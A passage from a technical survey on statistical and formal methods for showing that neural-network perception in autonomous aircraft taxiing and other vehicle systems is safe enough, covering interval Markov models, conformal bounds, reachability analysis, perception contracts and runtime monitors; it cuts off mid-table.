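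A developer can also reduce the testing needed by adding a second channel. If the two channels fail independently, the developer can multiply their failure probabilities, but Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low rates. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, extend an approach by Littlewood and Rushby that does not require the developer to evaluate the dependence between the channels. In this approach, one channel has a very low failure rate, and the other is simple enough for the developer to argue that it probably has no faults.

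Suppose the first channel fails in one taxi in 1,000, and there is a 1% chance that the second contains a fault. Both channels can fail together only if the second contains a fault, so the probability that both fail in a taxi is at most $10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-5}$. A neural network could serve only as the first channel, since nobody could credibly argue that it never errs. The second might be a short program that stops the aircraft when a sensor other than the camera shows that the aircraft is too far from the centreline. The argument would also have to cover failures of that sensor.

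### Ranges instead of single probabilities

An interval Markov model carries the uncertainty in the test data through to the probability that the system breaches the limit. Each transition has a range, such as 28.8% to 32.1%, instead of a single probability, such as 30.4%. A model checker then looks for the probabilities within these ranges that make a breach most likely. The probabilities out of each state must still add up to 1.

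The three-move route off the right side of the taxiway has an estimated probability of 0.9%. If each reading rate can vary by three standard errors in either direction, a hand calculation puts that probability between 0.5% and 1.4%. If the test images are independent, we can be more than 95% confident that all the ranges contain the true rates. Sampling error therefore matters less here than persistent darkness, which could plausibly raise the probability to 2.8%.

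The ranges can also allow for darkness if the developer makes them wide enough to include the network's error rates in both bright and dark images. The worst case then covers a run that takes place entirely in the dark. Under the rough assumptions behind the 2.8%, the route has a probability of 4.9% in such a run, so the model's upper bound would be at least 4.9%. This works only if the readings are independent once the light is fixed. If the network misreads a worn marking every time, the range has to extend to 100%, and the bound may become useless.

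Păsăreanu and colleagues used a different method to calculate confidence intervals for their taxiing model. Their program, FACT, first writes the breach probability as a formula in all the unknown transition probabilities, then finds the formula's smallest and largest values consistent with the image counts. The formula grows quickly with the length of the run, and FACT did not get past a horizon of 4 within two hours. In their published code, this horizon allows only three moves.

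To get even that far, they removed the transitions that never occurred in the data. For a two-move run, the only case they could solve both ways, keeping these transitions increased the computing time from 6 to 141 seconds and hardly changed the interval. In this model, common misreadings cause most breaches, so the rare ones add little. In a system good enough for aviation, common misreadings would have to be harmless, and the unobserved ones could account for most of the risk.

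Very small probabilities also caused numerical problems. When Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated the probability of a handover to the fallback, which was around one in a million, the intervals did not consistently widen as the required confidence rose. The researchers suspect the optimisation software. Aviation targets are at least as small, so a developer would need to check that software's accuracy before relying on such an interval.

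An interval Markov model avoids the large formula. The model checker works backwards from the last step and chooses the worst probabilities for one state at a time. The bound can be looser, because the worst probabilities may differ from step to step even when the true ones are fixed.

### When the error rate changes within a state

To construct the ranges, Cleaveland and colleagues divide the vehicle's possible positions into bins and calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate in each. They then widen each interval, because the rate can differ from one end of a bin to the other. They estimate this difference by fitting a smooth curve to the whole dataset, and extend the interval at both ends by the amount the curve rises or falls across the bin.

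For the intervals to be correct in all bins at once with 95% confidence, the developer divides the permitted 5% error among them. With 50 bins, each interval needs 99.9% confidence, which raises the upper bound for a bin with no failures from $3/n$ to $6.9/n$. This effect is fairly small. Using smaller bins widens the intervals more, because each bin contains fewer images. In large bins, the intervals must be widened because the detection rate varies more within each bin. In one of the team's tests, the detection rate is 50% at a distance of 35 m and falls as the distance increases. The interval for a 5 m bin at that distance must be widened by about 12 percentage points at each end, compared with only 2.5 for a 1 m bin.

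They tested an automatic brake on a car approaching a stationary obstacle. They measured a neural network's detection rate on 181,000 images from 500 simulated approaches at 6 m/s. They then ran the complete braking system 500 times, starting 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and the car crashed 330 times. The 95% confidence interval for the crash probability was 62% to 70%.

| Method | Did its range contain the measured crash probability? |
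|---|---|
| Single detection rate for each bin | Never |
| Confidence intervals without widening | Only with small bins |
| Confidence intervals with widening | With every bin width tested |
| Confidence intervals from the fitted curve alone | Not with small bins |

The first row shows that point estimates were unsafe to use even with 181,000 images. The last row shows the danger of trusting a curve. In a separate test with an artificial detector that followed exactly this type of curve, the curve's own intervals gave almost the same result as the true detection rates. But a real network may not follow such a curve, and the proof for the full method still assumes that the curve does not understate the change within any bin.

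The intervals may also be too narrow because they treat the images as independent, although each approach contributed about 360 of them. In the simulator, the widening may have compensated for this dependence, but the proof does not cover it. A system that crashes two times in three is also a much easier test than one that should fail once in 100,000 runs.

### A guarantee with two probabilities

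Peper and colleagues also use interval Markov models, and state their result as a nested guarantee:

$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\Big[\Pr_{\text{run}}(\text{safe}) \ge 1-\beta\Big] \ge 1-\alpha .$$

The inner probability is over the vehicle's runs and the outer one is over the data. Suppose $\beta$ is $10^{-5}$ and $\alpha$ is 5%. If many teams each collected a new dataset and repeated the analysis, at least 95% of them would get a correct lower bound on the probability of a safe run.

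The two numbers must stay separate, because a small $\beta$ does not make up for a large $\alpha$. If the dataset is one of the misleading 5%, the failure probability could be as high as 1. An assessor who treats $\alpha$ as a degree of doubt can therefore guarantee an overall failure probability of only about 5%. Reducing $\alpha$ to one in a million would mostly solve this problem. For a test without failures, that takes less than five times as much data, because the 3 in $3/n$ becomes 13.8. The main doubt would then be about the assumptions, since few developers could be that sure their images were independent.

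The published procedure also allows for less uncertainty than the guarantee requires. Cleaveland and colleagues divide $\alpha$ by the number of states, but the published procedure divides it only by the number of possible readings in a state. Its stated confidence therefore applies to the ranges of one state, while the guarantee requires the ranges of all the states to be correct together.

Peper and colleagues first applied the method to a simulated agent that must reach a waypoint within 100 steps without hitting a barrier. They divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 position estimates in each. From the usual starting point, the model guaranteed a success rate of at least 69%. In a later experiment it guaranteed at least 58%, although the agent succeeded in every test run. Those runs alone supported a success rate of at least 99.5%, so direct testing gave a much higher lower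 bound than the model for this system and starting point.

Tile size also had a large effect. In a separate comparison, reducing the tile width from one unit to half a unit raised the guaranteed success rate from 4% to 99.98%. A low guarantee can therefore result from a grid that is too coarse, even when the system is safe.

The second example was a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill, with a network estimating its position from images. The model guaranteed success with a probability of 99.91% from two starting states. In one of them, the car was already at top speed and about four steps from the goal, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of the climb.

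### Testing whether an old model fits a new environment

A taxiing model built from images of one airport may not be valid at another. Peper and colleagues test this by collecting new images with known positions and estimating the probability that the new error rates lie within the old ranges.

For each state, they first treat all possible sets of reading probabilities as equally plausible. They then use the counts from the new environment to update this to a distribution over the probabilities there, and draw many samples from it. The state's score is the share of samples that lie within all the old ranges.

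A low score can mean that the environment has changed or that there are too few new images. Suppose the old range for the rate of reading a straight heading as left is 28.8% to 32.1%. If 200 images from the new airport show a rate of 30.4%, the score for this range is about 39%, because 200 images are also compatible with rates well outside it. With 7,000 images and the same rate, the score would be over 99%.

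Peper and colleagues tested the method on the waypoint agent by adding a constant offset to its position estimates. They collected 1,000 runs in each environment.

| Environment | Successful runs | Median score over all states |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, four datasets | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Offset of 2.45 | 50.5% | 0 |
| Offset of 2.60 | 26.3% | 0 |
| Offset of 3.00 | 2.5% | 0 |

The scores perfectly separate the unchanged environments from all ten changed ones. But the smallest change in the test halved the success rate, which a developer would notice without a statistical method. The researchers left out smaller offsets because they could not be certain whether those environments were outside the model. In aviation, a change that raised the failure probability from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$ would be serious, and these results do not show whether the test would detect it.

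Peper and colleagues take the median of the state scores to get one score for the whole system. They reject the lowest score because states with few new images would dominate it. But their theorem covers only the most conservative way of combining the scores, so it does not support the confidence they report in the experiments.

The taxiing model shows how misleading a median can be. It has 15 states, so the median is the eighth-highest score. Six states are in the far left and far right bands. All six could score zero, and the median would still look good if the other nine scored well. This pattern is likely in practice, because an aircraft that taxis well at a new airport provides very little data far from the centreline.

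Even the lowest score overstates the probability that the whole model fits. The guarantee requires the ranges to hold in every state at once, and because the method treats the states as independent, that probability is the product of their scores. If all 15 states score 0.9, the product is only 0.21.

Peper and colleagues suggest that future versions could concentrate on the states that carry the most probability in the safety calculation. When failures are rare, those would again be the states near the centreline. It would be better to concentrate on the states where a change in the error rate most affects the breach probability. The developer could place the aircraft in those states to collect images, and separately report the states that still lack data.

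### Weighting errors by how often inputs occur

The mix of images in a test set rarely matches the mix in service. Software engineers call the distribution of inputs in service the operational profile. Dong and colleagues use it to estimate the probability that a network misclassifies the next input. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate

$$\lambda = \sum_i w_i\,\lambda_i ,$$

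where $w_i$ is the probability that an input in service falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the network's error rate within that cell. They estimate the weights from a dataset and the error rates by testing random variations of the inputs in each cell.

In a simple example with two-dimensional inputs and 62,500 cells, the unweighted average error rate was 0.30% and the weighted average was 0.49%. Both the errors and the inputs were concentrated near the boundary between the two classes. The error rate on the ordinary test set was 1.8%, almost four times the weighted estimate.

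Part of this gap may arise because, in cells that contain no data, the method treats the network's most common answer as correct. If the network gives the same wrong answer throughout such a cell, the method counts no errors there. Developers should therefore not use the network's own answers to label these cells.

Images have far too many possible cells to test them all. For a simulated underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues compressed each image to eight numbers, estimated the weights from those numbers, and tested a random sample of cells. They assumed that the dataset represented actual use, but acknowledged that developers often collect balanced training data instead, with similar numbers of images in each category.

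Weighting by frequency suits the sign detector, where every missed sign has the same rating, but for a steering network the weighted average can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose that in service 98% of images come from the centre band, 1.6% from the near bands and 0.4% from the far bands. TaxiNet's weighted offset accuracy would then be 83%, compared with 62% on the test set. If the network misread every far image, the weighted accuracy would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points, although the aircraft would have much more trouble returning from the edge.

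The weights also depend on the network, because its steering determines how often the aircraft reaches each offset. A developer who retrains the network must therefore estimate the operational profile again from runs in which the new network steers.

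## Guaranteeing the offset with error bounds that hold most of the time

A Markov model needs an error rate for every state, including states the aircraft seldom reaches. A developer can avoid estimating these rates by combining a statistical bound with a proof. The bound limits the size of the network's errors throughout a run and holds with high probability, say 99%. The proof shows that the aircraft stays within its safety limit in every run where the bound holds. A breach can happen only in a run where the bound fails, so its probability is at most 1%.

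In the one-line steering model, a line of algebra proves that errors of at most 2 m keep the offset within 2 m. That argument fails once the model includes the aircraft's heading, and the developer needs a computer to work out where the errors could take the aircraft.

### Reachable sets

A reachable set contains all the states a system can reach in a given time if its errors stay within given bounds. A reachability tool calculates this set one step at a time. Suppose the TaxiNet aircraft is within 1 m of the centreline with a heading error of at most 2 degrees, and the network's estimates are wrong by at most 0.5 m and 1 degree. The offset estimate is then at most 1.5 m and the heading estimate at most 3 degrees, in either direction. The steering formula gives an angle of at most $0.74 \times 1.5 + 0.44 \times 3 = 2.4$ degrees. After 0.33 seconds at 5 m/s, with the wheels 5 m apart, the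 offset is at most 1.06 m and the heading error at most 2.8 degrees. The tool repeats the calculation from this larger set.

The 2.8 degrees is too high because it combines a true heading of +2 degrees with an estimate of −3 degrees, which would be an error of 5 degrees. The real maximum is 2.2 degrees. A set that is too large still contains every state the aircraft can reach, so if the calculated set stays within the limit, the aircraft does too. But the excess builds up from step to step, and if the set crosses the limit, the aircraft may or may not be able to cross it. Tools reduce the excess by dividing the states into small cells or by tracking how the offset, heading and estimates depend on one another.

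As in the one-line model, the errors inside the bound can follow any pattern. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025), for example, considers the worst sequence of perception errors together with the worst outside disturbances.

### Turning past errors into a bound

Conformal prediction turns a set of past errors into a bound that covers a new error with a chosen probability, without assuming the shape of the distribution. Sort $N$ past error sizes from smallest to largest, $e_{(1)} \le \dots \le e_{(N)}$. To cover the new error with probability at least $1-\alpha$, use

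$$b = e_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The rule works because the new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $N+1$ errors. With 99 past errors and $\alpha = 1\%$, $k$ is 99, so the bound is the largest past error. With fewer than 99, $k$ is larger than $N$ and no finite bound is possible. In general, the developer needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ past errors.

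The ranking argument requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Errors on successive images from one taxi are not exchangeable, because each error resembles the one before. Whole taxis can be exchangeable if the developer draws them independently from the same mix of conditions as the next taxi. A taxi in fog is not exchangeable with 99 taxis in clear weather.

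The 1% is also an average over possible calibration datasets. If a developer uses the largest of 99 calibration errors as the bound, there is a 37% chance that new errors will exceed it more than 1% of the time. An airline would use the same bound on every flight, so a bound that is too low would affect them all. A nested guarantee, with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, requires 299 calibration errors.

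### Covering every step

A safety claim about a whole taxiing run needs error bounds that hold at every step. The simplest method sets a separate bound for each step and adds up the probabilities that they fail. To guarantee with 99% probability that all the bounds hold over 100 steps, each bound may fail with a probability of at most 0.01%, which requires at least 9,999 calibration errors per bound. The same 9,999 runs can supply the errors for all 100 bounds, because adding the probabilities does not require the steps to be independent.

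The developer can instead take the largest error in each run and apply the conformal rule to these maximum errors. Each run then counts as one sample, and 99 independent runs are enough.

| Claim | Runs for separate step bounds | Runs for a bound on the largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 99% over 100 steps | 9,999 | 99 |
| 99.999% over 1,800 steps | 180 million | 99,999 |

A bound on the largest error can be much wider than necessary for most of the run. Suppose the errors are normal and independent, with a standard deviation of 1 m for the first ten steps and 0.2 m for the next 90. Separate bounds for each step would be about 3.9 m for the first ten steps and 0.8 m afterwards, while the bound on the largest error would be 3.3 m throughout. If the error is instead constant within each run, the separate bounds are wider. For a standard deviation of 0.4 m, they are 1.6 m, and the bound on the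 largest error is 1.0 m.

As a compromise, the developer can multiply the error at each step by a weight before taking the largest, so that steps with typically large errors do not determine the bound for the other steps. The developer chooses the weights using one group of runs and calibrates the bound using another.

### Bounds that depend on the state

If a network's errors depend more on where the vehicle is than on how long it has been moving, the developer can set a separate error bound for each region of the state space. Waite and colleagues presented this method in February 2025 for regions along one dimension. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, December 2025) extended it to several dimensions.

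For each region, they take the largest error in each run while the vehicle is inside that region and apply the conformal rule to those values. They then add up the failure probabilities of the regions instead of the steps. With seven regions and a total failure probability of 5%, each region needs at least 139 runs that pass through it. Separate bounds for the 90 steps of their first test would need at least 1,799 runs.

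A genetic algorithm chooses the boundaries. It generates many random sets of boundaries, keeps the best half, and combines and alters them to produce new ones. The best boundaries give small error bounds in the regions the vehicle visits most and in those it visits early in the run, because early uncertainty has the most time to grow. The runs used to choose the boundaries cannot also be used to calibrate the bounds.

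The reachability tool Verisig takes the true measurement, adds the region's full range of errors and passes the result to the controller. When a reachable set crosses a boundary between regions, Verisig has to follow the part in each region as a separate branch, and the branches can multiply at every step. In December, Geng and colleagues therefore added a procedure that groups similar branches and encloses each group in one larger set.

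The main test system was Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from an image, and a second network controls the engine using that estimate and the true speed. Waite and colleagues compared the widest reachable set at any step, on a track 1.8 units long:

| Error bound, holding for 95% of runs | Widest reachable set |
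|---|---|
| One bound everywhere | 0.939 |
| A weighted bound for each time step | 0.225 |
| Seven equal regions | 0.203 |
| Seven regions chosen by the genetic algorithm | 0.115 |

With one global bound, the tool could narrow the car's position only to about half the track. The best choice of regions reduced this uncertainty by a factor of eight. The improvement depends on where the boundaries are, since five equal regions gave a set 0.520 wide, more than twice the width with four.

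These figures cover only starts in the middle fifth of the range used for calibration. The 95% guarantee is an average over the whole range, and all the failures could come from that fifth, so the guarantee for those starts alone is only 75%.

Time-dependent bounds come closer to the performance of region-based bounds than one global bound does. In the December tests on Mountain Car, the total width over all 90 steps was 4.36 with seven regions and 5.51 with the best time-dependent bounds, but the seven-region calculation took 256 hours instead of 48. On a model racing car that estimated its position by laser scanner, the best region-based result was only 0.5% smaller, at 2.456 m² against 2.469 m². The proven clearance from the wall was slightly larger with the region-based bounds, about 21 cm instead of 20 cm.

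Near the edge of a taxiway, too few runs may pass through a region to give it a finite error bound. Geng and colleagues merge a region that has no data with whichever neighbour has the smallest error bound. Merging can preserve the overall probability if they fix the regions before calibration, because runs seldom enter the empty region, but it is not evidence that the network is accurate there.

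The calibration runs must also use the same controller as the final system. Waite and colleagues leave to future work the use of data from other controllers and the transfer of guarantees from simulation to a real vehicle. When they blurred the Mountain Car images, the guarantee still held even though the network had never trained on blur, because the calibration images had the same blur. The bound can become invalid if conditions differ between calibration and use, but a difference between training and calibration only widens it.

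A developer with enough runs of the complete system can instead use a simpler method and apply the conformal rule directly to the largest offset in each run. With 99 runs, this bounds the offset in the next run with 99% probability, without an error bound or a reachability tool. Using them is still worthwhile if the developer needs to know how large the errors can become before the proof fails, or can show that error measurements from one controller apply to another.

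### Learned motion and sampled runs

Reachability tools need a model of how the vehicle moves. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, learn one from data when no reliable model exists. They use conformal prediction to bound the difference between the predicted and true states at each step, then check whether the predicted states, widened by these bounds, stay safe. If $V$ of $N$ randomly chosen starting states pass, their theorem gives

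$$\Pr(\text{safe run}) \;\ge\; \left(\frac{V}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta).$$

The square root allows for chance in the choice of starting states, with confidence $1-\delta$. In the experiments, $N$ is 2,000, $\alpha$ is 10% and $\delta$ is 5%. With these values, the formula guarantees only 83%, even if every starting state passes.

The factor $1-\alpha$ also requires the conformal bound to hold with 90% probability from each starting state separately. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees 90% only on average over all starts. Subtracting $\alpha$ from the term in brackets, instead of multiplying by $1-\alpha$, would avoid this requirement, and it would weaken the guarantee only slightly when nearly all starts pass.

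They tested the method on seven simulated control problems, including lane following. When balancing a pole on a cart, their controllers had a high guaranteed probability of safety for at least 50 steps, while controllers trained by other methods had no useful guarantee beyond 20. In most of the problems, adding up the step failures gave almost the same result as weighting the steps, because the bounds varied little over time.

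Another approach simulates many runs and uses the states they reach to estimate the reachable set. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, prove that the number of runs needed in the worst case grows roughly as

$$\left(\frac{R\,e^{LT}}{r}\right)^{n},$$

where $r$ is the permitted distance between the true and estimated sets, $R$ the size of the set of starting states, $T$ the duration, $n$ the number of state variables, and $L$ a limit on how quickly nearby runs can separate. Halving $r$ takes four times as many runs with two state variables, such as offset and heading, and 64 times as many with six. Choosing the starting states more cleverly helped in their experiments but did not remove this growth.

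An estimated set can contain 99.9% of runs and still miss a thin region far from the rest. This may not matter for a claim about the probability of a breach, since the permitted 0.1% already includes the missed runs. It becomes a problem if the developer treats the estimated set as complete, or if the starting states in service are distributed differently and the aircraft enters the missed region more often.

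### A generated camera

Conformal bounds cover the errors without describing the images that cause them. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* instead replaces the taxiing camera with a generative network that produces runway images for a given offset and heading. The researchers trained it on 10,000 simulator images, against a second network trained to distinguish those images from generated ones. Two extra inputs represent other variations, such as whether a centreline dash is visible.

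Joining the image generator to the taxiing network gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels, which is small enough to analyze exactly. The researchers divided the offsets and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification program found the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could produce, and the motion equations then gave the cells the aircraft could enter next.

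The aircraft stayed on the runway, whose edges were 10 m from the centreline, unless it started near an edge and pointed outward. It settled near the centre within 16 seconds from any starting offset on the runway and any initial heading error of up to 10 degrees. These results hold for every sequence of images that the generator can produce, so they involve no probability.

The proof assumes that the generator can produce every image the camera will take, which may be false. The training images came from a single 200 m stretch of runway, so the proof does not cover a runway crossing like the one where TaxiNet failed in other tests. The researchers also excluded the outer values of the two extra inputs, where the generator often produced flawed images. To test the assumption, they found the closest generated image to each training image. Most were close, but the proof requires an exact match,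 and a small difference in pixels can change a network's output.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, relax this premise. They assume that every real image is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of some generated image, and define the reachable set over all images within that distance. Their guarantee is semi-probabilistic because it covers the worst case over images but is statistical over starting states. They tested 2,000 starts for each problem, including taxiing in a flight simulator. Even if every start passes, this number can establish a probability of safety of at most 97%, with 95% confidence. Reducing the allowance for chance to $10^{-5}$ with the same formula would take about 18 billion starts, compared with 300,000 under the rule for tests without failures.

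More starts would not make the assumption about images more likely to hold. Ma, Wu and colleagues checked it by finding the closest generated image to each image in a test set, and the average difference between them fell as the generator was given more inputs. But the assumption concerns the largest difference in any condition the aircraft will meet. A single image of snow on the centreline could violate it without noticeably changing the average.

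### Perception contracts

A developer can also start from the proof and derive how accurate the network must be. A perception contract specifies the set of estimates the network may output for each true state. It must satisfy correctness, which means that the system stays safe whichever permitted estimates it receives, and conformance, which means that the real network's estimates always fall within the permitted sets.

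The one-line steering model with $k = 0.1$ shows what a contract can look like. To keep the next offset within 2 m, the error $e$ at offset $y$ must satisfy

$$\frac{0.9\,y - 2}{0.1} \;\le\; e \;\le\; \frac{0.9\,y + 2}{0.1}.$$

| True offset | Permitted error |
|---|---|
| 0 m | −20 m to +20 m |
| 1 m to the right | −11 m to +29 m |
| 2 m to the right | −2 m to +38 m |

A contract can therefore allow much larger errors than a single limit of 2 m, and it is strict only where an error would push the aircraft outward. The permitted errors would be much smaller for an aircraft with a heading, but would still depend on its position and direction.

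Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, derived contracts for a lane-keeping car and a farm robot. They fitted simple formulas to the network's typical output, including its bias. They then found the largest set of estimates around that output for which program-checking software could still prove the system safe, and measured how often the real network's estimates fell inside it. The share was above 90% in some conditions, but much lower in parts of the state space where their safety condition was very strict. The proof does not cover estimates outside the set, although such an estimate does not necessarily cause a failure.

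In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to an aircraft landing by camera. Their program fits a contract to measured errors and calculates the reachable set. If the set leaves the permitted approach path, the program divides the starting states, removes the lighting conditions with the worst estimates and repeats the process. After 12 rounds, it had found a range of conditions in which the calculated set stayed on the path. Some of the excluded conditions had nearly normal brightness, but glare from a low sun hid the runway markings. Eight of ten simulated landings in the excluded conditions failed.

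The proof's riskiest premise is that every estimate conforms to the contract. On about 40,000 samples, only 92.4% did. In another 30 simulated landings, 98.6% of 30,000 estimates conformed, which leaves an average of almost 14 nonconforming estimates per landing, so the proof may apply to few of these landings. All 30 stayed on the path, although one left the calculated reachable set. With 95% confidence, 30 successes alone show only that the failure probability is below about 10%.

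Conformal prediction could extend the contract to whole runs. For each run, the developer would find how much the contract must be widened to contain every error. They would then apply the conformal rule to these amounts and repeat the proof with the widened contract. If the proof still succeeded, the permitted failure probability would apply per run instead of per image.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses contracts while the vehicle is moving. The true state is then unknown, so the method reverses the contract. A second network infers a set of possible true states from the first network's estimate, and the controller responds to the most dangerous one. In simulations of cars following other vehicles in varied weather, the method prevented 33 of 45 safety violations and lengthened the corrected journeys by an average of 2.8%. Miao and colleagues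 attribute the 12 remaining failures to imperfect conformance, since the controller cannot respond to a dangerous state that is missing from the inferred set.

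## Estimating the offset probability during the taxi

A bound calculated before the taxi must cover every image the camera might take. Once the aircraft is moving, the system also has the latest image and its own recent estimates. In 2020, Asaadi and colleagues used this information to calculate the probability that the aircraft is currently within 2 m of the centreline, and to decide whether it should continue, slow down or stop.

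### The dynamic Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a set of variables with arrows between them. Each arrow represents a direct influence, and each variable has a probability distribution that depends on the variables pointing to it. A dynamic Bayesian network repeats the variables at every time step and adds arrows from one step to the next. The taxiing model has five variables per step:

| Variable | Possible values |
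|---|---|
| True lateral offset | Seven bands within 2 m of the centreline and one beyond 2 m on each side |
| Offset estimate | Six bands, with edges at the centreline and at 1 m and 2 m on either side |
| Heading estimate | Within 3 degrees of straight, or 3 to 20 degrees to either side |
| Camera image | A list of pixel values |
| Outlier flag | Yes or no |

The system observes every variable except the true offset. In the model, the true offset depends on its previous value, because the aircraft cannot move far in one step, and on the previous estimates, because the controller used them to steer. It also depends on the current image. The outlier flag marks an image unlike the training images, and the model should give that image less weight.

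To forecast the next step, the model calculates

$$\Pr(y_{t+1}=j) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} \Pr(y_{t+1}=j \mid y_t=i,\ \hat y_t,\ \hat\theta_t)\;\Pr(y_t=i),$$

where $i$ and $j$ are bands of the true offset $y$, and $\hat y_t$ and $\hat\theta_t$ are the network's latest estimates. Adding the probabilities of the seven inner bands gives the probability of being within 2 m. The forecast extends six steps of 0.33 seconds, or about two seconds. It should become less certain with each step, because no new images or estimates are available for the future.

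Asaadi and colleagues fitted the model to about 37,000 images from simulated taxi runs, for which the simulator supplied the true offset. One part of the model is a table of how the aircraft moves from band to band. It covers 162 combinations of previous offset, offset estimate and heading estimate, with an average of about 230 images for each and probably far fewer for the rare ones. The other part is a classifier that replaced their earlier Gaussian-process error model. Its 280 decision trees each apply a series of simple tests to the pixels, and together they give a probability for each offset band.

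The model has no variable for the true heading. If the network misjudges the heading, the model's forecast therefore starts from the same wrong value, and only later images can correct the error.

### The 30% rule

In the simulated scenario where the model was about 95% sure that the aircraft was within 2 m, the claim held by a wide margin, because Asaadi and colleagues treat it as false only when the probability of being outside reaches 30%. They chose this threshold using their industrial partner's engineering judgement, to balance the risk of leaving the runway against the drawbacks of stopping too often. The system then combined the probability with a simple model of how likely the aircraft was to run off the side, and issued a command to stop, slow down or continue.

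A threshold of 30% minimises the expected loss if ignoring a breach is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as stopping unnecessarily. That ratio may be reasonable for a 2 m breach on a wide runway, especially as the system can decide again a third of a second later. If a breach were likely to take the aircraft off the pavement, the threshold should be much lower.

The rule also works badly when the model has no relevant data. For observations unlike those used to fit it, the model gives all nine offset bands the same probability. Two of the nine are beyond 2 m, so the exceedance probability is 22%, and the rule on its own would let the aircraft continue. A developer could prevent this by requiring a minimum amount of information before the aircraft may continue at full speed.

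Asaadi and colleagues tested the rule in simulated conditions that were not used to build the network or the model. They compared it with simply checking whether the network's offset estimate was beyond 2 m.

| Network's training images and test conditions | True breaches recognised: network | True breaches recognised: Bayesian model | Safe moments recognised: network | Safe moments recognised: Bayesian model |
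|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons; tested clear, 7:30 am | 95% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Same network; clear, 10:15 am | 87% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Same network; overcast, 7:30 am | 85% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons; tested overcast, 12:15 pm | 1% | 99% | 100% | 80% |
| Same network; clear, 11:45 am | 20% | 80% | 100% | 98% |

In the last two rows, the Bayesian model recognised fewer safe moments than the network, which recognised 100% of them. That 100% is weak evidence of accuracy, because a network that always placed the aircraft near the centreline would also recognise every safe moment while missing every breach.

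The overcast result is the best evidence that the model can catch the network's failures, since both used the same images and only the network failed. The clear-day result is less encouraging because the model missed a fifth of the breaches in ordinary weather. The perfect scores are hard to interpret without knowing how many independent breaches they are based on.

### From one moment to a whole taxi

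The 95% applies to one image in one run, and the model recalculates it three times a second. A regulator's target of $10^{-5}$ per flight is an average over all flights, including those where the model is wrong.

If the model is calibrated, the average of its momentary exceedance probabilities over many taxis equals the share of time the aircraft spends outside the limit. For example, a calibrated probability of 5% at every step would mean an average of 90 steps outside the limit in a taxi of 1,800 steps. However, checking the model's calibration at probabilities near $10^{-5}$ would take about as much data as counting the breaches directly.

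The momentary probability is more useful as a trigger for an intervention. Let $P_0$ be the probability per taxi that the aircraft would leave the pavement if nothing intervened. Then

$$P_{\text{harm}} \;\le\; P_0\,(c + m + \ell) + F\,h .$$

The first three terms are shares of these would-be departures: $c$ is the share in which the cause of the network's failure also disables the monitor, $m$ the share that the monitor misses for other reasons, and $\ell$ the share that it detects too late. $F$ is the expected number of false stops per taxi, and $h$ is the probability that a false stop causes harm, for instance because another aircraft is landing on the same runway.

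If $P_0$ is 1 in 1,000 and false stops are harmless, the target of $10^{-5}$ requires $c + m + \ell$ to be at most 1%. To support each number with 95% confidence, a developer would need 3,000 taxis without a departure and 300 would-be departures that the monitor stopped in time. Together these give at least 90% confidence in the result, with about a hundredth of the 300,000 flights a direct test would require. The difficulty is finding 300 independent departures that resemble the ones a good network would cause. Departures caused by a deliberately bad network may be easier to detect.

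**Missed alarms.** The percentages in the table are shares of images, while $m$ is a share of departures. If misses were independent, a monitor that recognised 80% of breaches would almost never miss six images in a row. But if misses persist from one image to the next, the same monitor could miss every image in one departure out of five.

Consider an aircraft at 5 m/s that would leave the pavement two seconds, or 10 m, after passing the 2 m limit. Braking at 2 m/s² takes 6.25 m. The remaining 3.75 m gives the monitor 0.75 seconds, or about two images, to detect the breach and apply the brakes. If the aircraft had already slowed to 2.5 m/s, braking would take only 1.6 m and the monitor would have 3.4 seconds, or about ten images. An early command to slow down therefore reduces $\ell$ without the disruption of a stop.

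**False alarms.** Recognising 98% of safe moments still leaves about 36 false alarms in a taxi of 1,800 steps, and recognising 80% leaves about 360. Limiting false stops to one in 100 taxis would require a false-alarm rate below about 6 per million steps, if the alarms were independent. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce $F$ but increase $\ell$.

If 5% of departures from the pavement have a cause that also disables the monitor, the probability of one is at least $5 \times 10^{-5}$, however good the monitor is otherwise. The Bayesian model uses the same camera as the network, so dirt on the lens or a missing centreline could affect both. Valentin and colleagues' consistency check for the landing system has the same weakness when errors at different runway corners are correlated.

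### Monitors with other sensors

One way to reduce shared failures is to measure the offset without the camera. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, built such a system around Boeing's taxiing platform for the same DARPA programme. As Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes it, three monitors estimate the offset by conventional methods:

| Monitor | How it estimates the offset | When the system uses it |
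|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Adds up the measured velocity over time | Normally |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline by its edges and pattern | When satellite data are missing or less accurate |
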